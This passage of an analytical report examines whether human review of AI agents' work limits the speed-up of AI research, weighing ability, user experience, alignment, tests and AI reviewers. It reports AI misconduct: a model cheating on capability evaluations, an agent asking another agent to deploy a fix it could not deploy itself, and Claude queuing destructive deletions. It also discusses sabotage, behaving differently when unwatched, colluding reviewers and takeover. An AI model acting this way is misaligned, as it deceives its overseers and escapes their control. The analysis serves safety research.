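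In the poll described earlier, the median staff estimate was four times as much output as without AI, a smaller gain than the eightfold increase in code. The gap resembles the losses that Demirer and colleagues measured between code and releases, but the two figures use different baselines, so their ratio doesn't measure the loss. Self-estimates are also unreliable. Studies cited by He and colleagues found little or no measurable benefit from early coding assistants, even though developers thought well of the tools.

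Counting code can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Epoch AI, a research organization, used language models to estimate the effort behind contributions to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. It treats such estimates as an upper bound on the time that AI saves, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. An eightfold rise in code could include many experiments and small tools that nobody would otherwise have thought worth writing, which can be useful without making research eight times faster.

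According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down anymore. She named verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks, and singled out the automated systems that build and test each change. More trust in agents would not reduce the load on those systems unless the team ran fewer automated tests.

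OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio counts all human working time, while the output multiplier m counts only the time spent specifying and checking tasks. The two can still be compared if an agent-workday is worth a day of skilled human work. In the earlier example, m was at most 4 under full review, so researchers would have to spend more than three quarters of their day specifying and checking tasks to reach 3.1. More likely, they check only part of the agents' work, or an agent-workday is worth less than a human one.

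The same company found that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. An intervention differs from a review because the person helps the agent finish instead of deciding whether to use the result. Time spent on interventions reduces the benefit of reviewing less. Suppose they add an average of half an hour to the eight-hour task from the previous section. Then m falls from 3.2 to 2.7 under full review, and from 8.9 to 5.7 with one fifth of the work reviewed. Cutting review would then roughly double output instead of nearly tripling it.

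### Other things that could hold research back

Less checking will not help much if agents often cannot do the work, and LinearB's data suggest that this is a problem in software. The best-performing organizations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's, and the weakest merged only 37% of agents'. Some of the unmerged requests were probably stuck in a queue, but others were probably not good enough. Poor work also slows review, since reviewers have to explain what is wrong and look at the corrected version, so poor code may explain part of the apparent shortage of reviewers.

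Agents' lack of ability may be an even bigger constraint in research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing flat performance. If he is right, agents can be producing much more code without getting much better at research, and a laboratory could stop reviewing their work altogether and still see little more progress. But we can't tell from a flat score how much of the failure comes from inability and how much from reward hacking, which better alignment could reduce.

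Chen and Stratton expect the review bottleneck to shrink if agents write better code that needs less manual checking, though their data do not yet show this. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer and colleagues also expect better AI to relieve some of the bottlenecks. But *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* divides software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and argues that better models alone will not automate the first or the last.

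Deciding what to do can take more time than checking. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a study based on interviews with people who use AI in software work, one participant estimated that two thirds of the time goes into refining specifications. If review took up the whole remaining third, halving it would raise output per human hour by 20%, and removing it entirely would raise output by 50%. In the earlier eight-hour example, review takes four fifths of the human time, so removing it would raise output fivefold. We cannot tell from one person's estimate which case is more typical, but the benefit of trust depends heavily on how long people need to explain what they want.

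Choosing research questions also slows the work. A software customer can often say which feature is missing, while a researcher may need weeks to find out which experiment is worth running. If agents can run ten times as many experiments but people can think of only twice as many good ones, most of the extra capacity will go to weak ideas. Reviewing the results less would not improve the ideas, and it might make them worse if researchers get their best ideas from studying earlier results closely.

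Computing power is the constraint that the software studies are least able to test. Most software firms can try out a new feature without using many chips, so their experience reveals little about a laboratory where experiments compete for a limited supply of them. But agents also need computing power. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer meanwhile grew by a factor of only about 1.7, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company could afford this because $856 is small next to an engineer's salary. A laboratory short of chips would have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

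These constraints can also reinforce one another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops in which better AI helps people build still better AI. The strength of each loop depends on the product of its elasticities, which measure how much each step responds to the step before it. Suppose, for example, that a 1% improvement in AI yields 0.5% more usable research work, and that 1% more research work yields a 0.8% improvement in AI. The product is 0.4, so each improvement leads to a smaller one and the effect dies out. If less checking doubled the gain in usable research work to 1%, the product would rise to 0.8, and progress would speed up considerably but still would not sustain its own acceleration.

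Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated from existing data that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. Tight limits on review could explain this result, but so could tight limits on computing power or ability, because a weak link anywhere in a loop weakens the whole loop.

### How much of the delay review can explain

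The GitHub data put an upper limit on how much human review slows software releases. Developers who adopted all three kinds of AI tool opened 2.5 times as many pull requests but published only 1.3 times as many releases, about half as many as if releases had kept pace with pull requests. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists integration, testing, release work and customer demand alongside review as limits between pull request and release, so review alone accounts for only part of the shortfall.

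The company studied by He and colleagues relaxed its reviews, which allows a different estimate of how much review limits output. Its reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests at the end of the period as at the start. If the company had still required comments on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had found no more time, the total number could have grown only to 1.7 times its starting level instead of 3.1 times. The final volume would have been about 46% lower. Requiring only that a person look at 89% of pull requests, as before, would have reduced it by about 24%. Reviewers might have found more time if they had been required to, so these percentages are probably too high. They are also based on the number of pull requests, which may overstate useful output.

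Nobody has published a comparable measurement for AI research, but the earlier formulas give a rough idea. Suppose again that instructions take half an hour for an eight-hour task, that a review takes two hours, and that people review everything. The share of the remaining research time that goes to review then depends on how much of the original work people can delegate:

| Share of research time that people can delegate | Review as a share of the time that remains |
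| --- | --- |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 44% |

These figures leave out time in review queues, which would raise them, and time spent waiting for experiments or helping agents that get stuck, which would lower them. In a laboratory that can delegate about half of its research, review probably accounts for roughly a fifth of the delay, and more if its reviewers are overloaded. Review becomes the largest constraint only when agents can do most of the other work.

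## How ability, experience and alignment each reduce checking

People now let agents do much more without approval than they did in 2025. Better alignment may be part of the reason, as the argument requires. But agents have also become more capable, their users have gained experience, and companies have changed how their products ask for approval. Any of these changes can reduce checking, but not all of them make it safe to check less.

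### What people let agents do

The most detailed public data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command, but users could turn on auto-approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. Claude Code works in *turns*, which end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people interrupted about 9%.

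Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which need more help. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so some of the time spent on interruptions goes to specifying the task. Someone who approves every command automatically may still read the finished code closely, so the auto-approval rate is a poor measure of the review share q.

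The longest turns also grew. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump with each new model if capability alone had caused it. This is weak evidence that something besides capability contributed, because people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and a jump in ability would then appear as a smooth rise in use. The longest turns shortened somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled, and then recovered when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

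Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. METR, an independent organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares this estimate with its data from Claude Code, where only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

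As Anthropic acknowledges, these numbers measure different things, because an agent may do five hours of human work in much less time. A 50% success rate also doesn't justify skipping checks, since the researcher in the earlier example should review an eight-hour task whenever the chance of a serious fault exceeds 5%. So there could be an overhang in ability without one in trustworthiness. But if people trust agents less than the agents deserve, research could speed up without further progress in alignment, as people came to trust agents more.

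More recent figures show people handing AI larger pieces of work. In Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research. In February the share was below 1%, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where humans play no part, and "leads" is AL4. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close human direction, and none was at AL5.

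The index measures how much people delegate, not how much they check. Someone supervising a task at AL4 might read all the agent's work or very little of it. Anthropic also relies heavily on automated supervision. In August, a monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions before the agents acted on them and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

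Even so, supervision takes up more of the staff's attention than before. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study from October 2026, which found that setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. Agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. By August, employees' agents were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that, in some teams, reading everything the agents produced could have taken more than half of the working week. Total checking time can rise even when people check each piece of work less, if the amount of work grows faster.

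The one close look outsiders have had at these gains is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR found that most of the gain still came from people using AI as an assistant, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in capabilities. The lack of such evidence makes it less likely that checking will soon stop progress at Anthropic, though checking could still be slowing it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,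 so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from people checking less.

### Why these figures do not isolate alignment

An agent that succeeds twice as often on hard tasks needs fewer interventions, even if it is no more honest than before. Greater ability could therefore explain the whole fall in interventions at Anthropic. Experience can also reduce interventions, even if the agent doesn't change, because users learn which tasks it does well and how to describe them.

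Habit also reduces checking, but it doesn't make it safer to check less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, but the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

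Anthropic tested how closely people read these requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one that Claude had asked to run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did so after they had seen 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual about the damage. The drop may also partly reflect that testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Still, the agent did not become safer during the session, so alignment cannot explain why people checked less as it went on.

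A change in product design can quickly reduce the number of human approvals, even if the model stays the same. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews each action instead of the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In the same study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The developer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the classifier still misses 11%. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an earlier feature, Plan Mode, in which users approve a whole plan in advance instead of each step.

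Alignment training probably did contribute something. Anthropic trains Claude in ambiguous situations, rewarding it for pausing to ask instead of assuming. Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, while users interrupt only slightly more often. A person can watch an agent less closely if it asks at the right moments. But the agent must also be able to recognize what it doesn't know, and Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Each question also takes some of the user's time, so this kind of alignment saves labor only if the questions replace more checking than they add.

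People may also keep checking a system they think highly of. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study of 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano. Each student watched seven short videos and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer that the researchers presented as an AI system's, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and chose how they would use it on a similar task in future. They could reject its help, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully.

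Students gave a trust rating of 3 or 4 in 217 of the 392 trials, but in 172 of those (79%) they still chose to verify the answer or reject the system's help. They chose full delegation in 12% of the trials rated 3 and 42% of those rated 4. But a student who rated the system one point above their own average had about 15 times the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation. In this report's terms, the rating measures students' opinion of the system, while their choice of whether to verify is closer to trust.

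Students also became more willing to delegate as the session went on. At the same trust rating, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each task, making them about 3.3 times as high on the seventh task as on the first. The students may have learned something about the system, grown comfortable with it or become tired, and Chiatti and colleagues cannot tell which. The students were also only stating an intention, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly. Researchers on a deadline have stronger reasons to skip a check, but they also have more to lose. Still, the results suggest that when a laboratory comes to trust its agents more, its checking may not fall by a similar amount.

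To isolate the effect of alignment, a company could train two versions of one model that are equally able but differ in how well they follow their users' intentions. It could assign each user a version at random, without saying which, and compare how much the users check and how many faults they miss. None of the figures above comes from a comparison like this.

### The faults that checking guards against

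How much alignment could reduce checking depends on what people are checking for. Consider again the researcher who asks an agent to find out why a training run crashed. The agent's work could be faulty in at least five ways:

| Fault | Example | Effect of greater ability | Effect of better alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest error | It blames a lack of memory when corrupted data caused the crash | Makes errors rarer | Helps only if the agent suspects an error and says so |
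| False reporting | It claims to have tested a fix that it never ran | Gives it less reason to pretend, but makes false reports more convincing | Removes the cause |
| Gaming the measure of success | It switches off the check that reports crashes | Gives it less need for loopholes, but helps it find them | Removes the cause |
| Exceeding the permitted scope | It deletes a colleague's jobs to free up machines | Prevents misunderstandings about what it may do | Stops it from ignoring limits that it understands |
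| Deliberate sabotage | It repairs the crash and plants a subtle flaw in the model | Makes sabotage harder to detect | Removes the cause |

An AI's harmful actions can have different causes, and preventing them takes different kinds of research. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and lined up deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The auto mode classifier stopped it. Claude may have misjudged what the commands would do, in which case a more able model would have avoided them, or it may have known and gone ahead anyway. A reviewer who sees only the commands cannot easily tell which happened.

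Many of the faults that users complain about have little to do with a lack of ability. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user hadn't expected, leaving out cases where the agent couldn't do the task. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories, including overstepping the authority the user had granted and misrepresenting what the agent had done. People post about experiences that annoy them, so these numbers don't measure how common the failures are.

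Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. The earlier calculations treated the damage from a missed fault (D) and the chance that a review catches it (d) as independent. If the most damaging faults are also the hardest to catch, reviews prevent less damage than those calculations imply.

Suppose an agent makes a serious honest error in 5% of its eight-hour tasks and games the measure of success in another 1%. If a missed fault wastes 50 hours, checking saves time only when more than 5% of tasks have faults. A more able model that made 80% fewer honest errors would lower the total from 6% to 2%, so the researcher could stop checking. Perfect alignment with no gain in ability would lower it only to 5%, where checking just breaks even. For everyday tasks, this laboratory would therefore gain more from ability. If a missed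 fault wastes 2,000 hours, the threshold falls to 0.125%. Even a model that made no honest errors would have a fault rate of 1%, eight times the threshold, and only better alignment could lower it further. As agents become more able, misalignment accounts for a larger share of their remaining faults.

Better alignment may speed up research without reducing checking, though. If the agent disguises gamed results well, reviews might catch only 10% of them. If the agent makes no honest errors and a missed fault wastes 2,000 hours, gamed results waste an average of 20 hours per task. A two-hour review prevents only two of those 20 hours, so the researcher gains nothing by reviewing. Removing the gaming would save the researcher at most two hours of review per task, but it would save the laboratory up to 20 hours of wasted work. For faults that people rarely catch, better alignment speeds up research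 mainly by preventing this waste.

### How cheating distorts a measure of ability

Gaming also makes it harder to know how able a system is. METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the time people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software.

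METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Scored this way, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. R&D World reports that discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, but with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because this also removed the data for several of the longest tasks.

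A user who looks only at whether the tests pass would believe that Sol can handle 270-hour tasks. One who checks how it passed them would find that, even on much shorter tasks, it does what they asked only half the time. METR could count only the cheating it detected, so the 11.3-hour estimate may still be too high.

These figures also put rough limits on how much alignment could lengthen the tasks that people delegate to Sol. An equally able model that never cheated would have a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it failed every task that Sol cheated on, and more than 270 hours if it completed them all. So better alignment might add nothing to the time horizon, or it might multiply it by more than 20. The upper end is implausible, since METR did not believe that Sol was far ahead of other leading models, according to The Decoder. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more,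 so any estimate in that range is unstable. METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

Sol was among the most capable models of its time, so its gaming is evidence that gaming does not disappear as models become more able. But one model cannot show that ability makes gaming more common. OpenAI may have trained Sol in a way that happened to reward gaming, and another company's equally able model might cheat much less.

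### How much a clean record can justify

A researcher might not care why an agent makes mistakes as long as it makes few. They could review its work and stop once they have found no serious faults for long enough.

Statistics gives a simple rule for how long that takes. If the agent's fault rate is p and its tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no faults in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the fault rate. For eight-hour tasks that take two hours each to review, it implies:

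| Fault rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed | Time spent reviewing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60 | 120 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 600 hours |
| 0.125% | 2,400 | 4,800 hours |

The 60 clean reviews in the top row are enough for work in which a missed fault wastes 50 hours, and they take one person three weeks. If a missed fault wastes 2,000 hours, the researcher needs the 2,400 in the bottom row, which would take 30 people about a month. These figures assume that reviews catch every serious fault. If they catch only 80%, as in the earlier example, the researcher needs 75 clean reviews instead of 60, or 3,000 instead of 2,400. If reviews catch every serious fault and one turns up, the totals rise from 60 to about 95 and from 2,400 to about 3,800.

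The same rule suggests that experience alone could justify some of the rise in auto-approval. Suppose a Claude Code user had checked every session thoroughly and never found a serious fault. After 50 sessions, the upper bound on the fault rate would be 6%. After 750 sessions it would be 0.4%, low enough to stop checking tasks where a fault wastes 50 hours, but not those where it wastes 2,000. Real users do find faults, and they don't check every session thoroughly, so their records justify a smaller reduction in checking. But a careful user could reasonably give an unchanged agent much more freedom after a year than on the first day.

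A laboratory has less time to build such a record, because its models change. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. A month of reviewing might establish that one of them has a very low fault rate just as researchers switch to the next. The old record is still some evidence about the new model if the two are similar, but nobody can be sure in advance that the new model doesn't have a new fault.

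The reviewed tasks also have to resemble the ones the researcher will leave unchecked. If an agent misreads a certain kind of data file, 2,400 clean reviews of work without such files would not reveal the error. If the agent makes the same mistake every time it reads such a file, a hundred tasks that use the same file are closer to one test than to a hundred.

The biggest problem is that an agent may behave differently when it expects people to review its work. Suppose it games none of the tasks that it expects people to review and 2% of the others. A researcher who reviews only tasks of the first kind will find no faults, no matter how many they review. After n clean reviews, the upper bound on the fault rate in the work they stop reviewing is 3/n plus however much worse the agent might behave when it expects no review. More reviews reduce only the first term, so if the researcher cannot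 rule out a difference of two percentage points, the bound will never fall below 2%. That is 16 times too high when a missed fault wastes 2,000 hours.

Random checks help with this. If the researcher chooses what to review only after the agent has finished, and the agent cannot guess the choice, the sample fairly represents the unreviewed work too. But an agent inside a laboratory may have access to documents describing which work people review. It may also correctly infer that nobody will rerun an experiment that took a month of computing time.

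Random checks are also unlikely to catch an agent that waits for a rare opportunity. Suppose one task in 10,000 lets an agent do serious harm undetected, for example by weakening the tests for its successor. A random sample of 2,400 tasks has about a 21% chance of including at least one such task, so an agent that would take every such opportunity could easily have a perfect record.

Evidence about alignment can address both problems. Researchers can stage thousands of situations in which a model seems to have an opportunity to cheat and no reason to expect a check, instead of waiting for real ones. They can also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs that it is trying to satisfy the test instead of the user. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought for METR's evaluation. If many such tests reveal no difference between how a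 model behaves when it expects a check and when it doesn't, researchers have better grounds for using its record on reviewed work to judge work that nobody reviews. However, a model may behave well only because it recognizes that a situation is staged, and it may not write down everything that influences its actions.

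## Ways to reduce checking without better alignment

In January 2023, Tom Davidson published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* on the forum LessWrong, drawing lessons from a model of how quickly AI could go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. In the model, AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which speeds up further progress.

One commenter asked how people could come to hand over nearly all AI research to AI. As AI improves, the commenter argued, its remaining weakness will increasingly be an inability to produce work that people trust enough not to review. A company that had solved this problem for systems just short of human level would, in effect, already have made automated alignment research possible. The commenter granted that this would not hold if AI research only involved making training work better, and never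 finding and fixing new failures such as dishonesty, but expected those failures to be the main obstacle to automation.

If this is right, no company can automate its capabilities research completely without also gaining what it needs to automate safety research.

A reply agreed that lack of trust could be the last bottleneck but listed other ways around it. Companies could split research into narrow tasks for AI systems that they don't consider dangerous, or have different systems check each other's work for deception. They could also train a system against deception so extensively that it would mistake any real chance to deceive people for another test. They might also go ahead without trusting their systems, or trust them wrongly because the systems had deceived them. Another reply described the pressure to go ahead without trust, since a developer that pauses for months of safety research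 may lose to a more reckless one. It added that AI systems selected for producing good results while under control would seem to work well until they were collectively able to take over.

Davidson's post distinguishes what AI could readily automate from what people let it automate. He expects caution to keep humans a bottleneck in the wider economy for some time, even if there is strong evidence that AI is safe. But he expects much less delay in AI research, where he thinks regulation will apply less strongly and companies have more reason to use their own systems.

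### Whether full delegation requires alignment

Whether the commenter's claim holds depends on what people have to trust. If an agent writes a faster version of a routine, a researcher can time it and compare its output with the original's. The researcher is then relying on the test, so the agent's honesty hardly matters.

When an agent spends two days investigating a crashed training run, it decides what to examine, which results to ignore and what to report, and the researcher sees few of those decisions. Checking the final diagnosis may not reveal that the agent overlooked a better one. To rely on this work unchecked, the researcher has to trust the agent's judgment and honesty over the whole task.

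A system may also be more capable than the people who check it, so they cannot follow its work even if they read all of it. Formal methods sometimes help. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it. A computer later certified it. Most decisions in AI research have no formal proof, so people would have to rely on what they know about the system itself.

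The equivalence therefore fails for narrow outputs. A company could automate much of its research by accepting only what it can test, and still have no reason to believe an agent's opinion about whether a model is safe. The equivalence is more convincing for long, open-ended tasks. A company with good grounds for letting agents choose experiments, interpret them and report the results unchecked would have much of what it needs to automate safety research too. But a company might also delegate those tasks without good grounds.

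The commenter also asked how aligning a human-level system would differ from aligning the one just before it. One difference is that people may have trusted the weaker system partly because they could still catch its mistakes, and they lose that reason for trust once they can no longer follow the work.

### Splitting work into small tasks

If a researcher gives an agent 20 two-hour tasks instead of one 40-hour task, the agent makes fewer decisions that the researcher doesn't see. Sabotage also becomes harder, because an agent with access to only a small part of a project has less information about where a flaw would do damage.

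The main drawback of splitting work into small tasks is the time it takes to explain each one. If a two-hour task still needs half an hour of instructions, the output multiplier m under full review is 2, compared with 3.8 for a 40-hour task. To get back to 3.8, the researcher would have to review only about one small task in 20. An agent could divide up the work and write the instructions itself, but then the researcher would have to trust how it divided the work.

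Splitting the same work into smaller pieces doesn't seem to reduce the total number of faults. Anthropic sells a tool called Code Review, in which several agents examine each pull request, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports the company's figures from its own use. The tool found an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50 lines. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. The tool may find a larger share of the faults in small changes, which would favor splitting.

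Some faults come from how pieces of work fit together. One agent might remove unusual examples from a dataset while another analyzes the data on the assumption that they are still there. Each agent's work could pass its own review. Software has a similar problem. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says the company continuously scans its test environment for weaknesses that come from wrong assumptions between services.

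Agents can also get around the divisions. Anthropic had an agent that investigated alerts from the company's live systems. It could read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it couldn't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude instance over Slack, on its own initiative, to deploy the fix. A human review step stopped the request. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to account for which other agents it can reach.

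Splitting work into pieces scales badly because the instructions and the connections between pieces increase with the amount of work, and because the researcher gives up most of the benefit of agents that can work for a week.

### Tests and proof checkers

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and eight experimental programs, mostly in optimization theory and physical science. If each paper or program took three working days to review, one person would need more than seven months to review them all. The two researchers have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked.

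They describe three levels at which people can establish trust in a result:

- **Mechanical checks**, such as proof checkers and reruns, show that a proof is valid or a computation repeatable, but not that it was the right thing to prove or compute.
- **Judgment by agents** can address that question cheaply, but the reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that did the work.
- **Judgment by people** is more independent, but people have too little time and may lack the expertise.

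The strongest mechanical check is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. If Lean accepts a proof that relies on no unproved assumptions, nobody has to read the proof to know it is valid. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, which Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet done for their agents' proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force drives the fluid. The agents took 88 hours to produce the proof, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took 17 more. The formal statement still had to be compared with the claim, and mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote their paper.

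A checker can be faulty. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built a program that computed bounds for optimization problems and produced certificates that a separate program could check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck. None of the other 81 bounds turned out to be false, but their certificates, about 30% of the total, had not proved them.

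Most AI research involves experiments and code, so laboratories have to rely more on tests than on proofs. Tests miss situations that nobody thought to include or that are hard to produce. When the open-source project storaged (2026) had a language model review its code, most of the problems found were in error paths, the parts of a program that run only when something goes wrong. The project's developers note that automated tests cover these parts poorly. An agent that games its measure of success may also find gaps in the tests on its own.

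Repeating an experiment requires a record of how it was run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Of these, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems used their results to decide what to do next without human input. Only one of the nine had an external check on those results inside the loop, and that system predates language-model agents. A laboratory could fairly easily keep better records of its own agents' work.

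Once a laboratory has a good test, it can check any amount of work and pay only for computing power. No other way to reduce checking scales as well for narrow outputs. Writing the test costs more than running it, and for many research questions nobody knows what the test should be.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can consider questions that are too vague for a test, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Clinton reports that several AI reviewers now read each change at Anthropic, with each reviewer looking for a particular kind of problem, and that the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. People also check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward risky changes. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

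The best-known evidence for this approach is a retrospective analysis by Anthropic, which found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. All of those bugs had got past the company's existing checks, so catching a third of them would have been a real improvement. But the analysis left out the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and the AI reviewer might have missed many of those. The finding is therefore much better evidence for adding an AI reviewer than for removing the human one.

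The figure may also be too optimistic about agents' work. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed in their own code, and an AI reviewer may be better at finding a person's mistakes than those of another copy of itself. The choice of model matters too. According to the software vendor Tenki, Anthropic ran its review tool on the changes that had introduced one particular bug, and Claude Opus 4.7 found it while the earlier Opus 4.6 did not. A newer model's success on old bugs overstates what a reviewer would have caught at the time. A laboratory that uses its newest model both to write and to review code doesn't have the advantage of a reviewer that is newer than the writer.

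Giving each AI reviewer a separate, narrow task probably helps, since each spends more effort on its own subject. Clinton claims that such reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots", but narrow tasks don't make copies of one model independent. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes.

If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, then n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For nine judges to be equivalent to two, ρ must be about 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones. If each judge catches a third of the faults, nine independent judges would together miss fewer than 3% of them, while two would miss 44%. Using models from different developers reduces the correlation but does not eliminate it.

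Human reviewers also miss errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite research in which reviewers missed most of the errors that experimenters had planted. In their own collection, agents found every error known so far before a person had looked at it. An AI reviewer can also notice things that people wouldn't. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes how the tool flagged a change that would have broken a service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

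Tessl reports that, according to Anthropic, a review of this depth typically costs $15 to $25. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each developer opened about 44 pull requests a month, so reviewing them all this way would cost roughly $660 to $1,100 per developer per month. The company was spending $856 per developer on its coding agent, so the reviews would about double the bill. Clinton expects total costs to grow with the amount of code while the cost of each review falls. AI review can therefore keep up with AI output as long as a laboratory is willing to commit the money and chips.

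Using AI reviewers also depends partly on alignment. A reviewer may approve work it hasn't examined in order to finish quickly, just as an agent may report a test it never ran. If the writer and the reviewer are copies of one misaligned model, they may even have the same reason to let a flaw through. Giving them separate permissions and logging their messages makes it harder for them to cooperate, but people still need some evidence that the reviewer is examining the work.

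Many software organizations don't collect that evidence. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote, but only 22% said theirs track defects that reach users. An organization that doesn't track these defects can't easily tell whether its reviewers deserve its trust.

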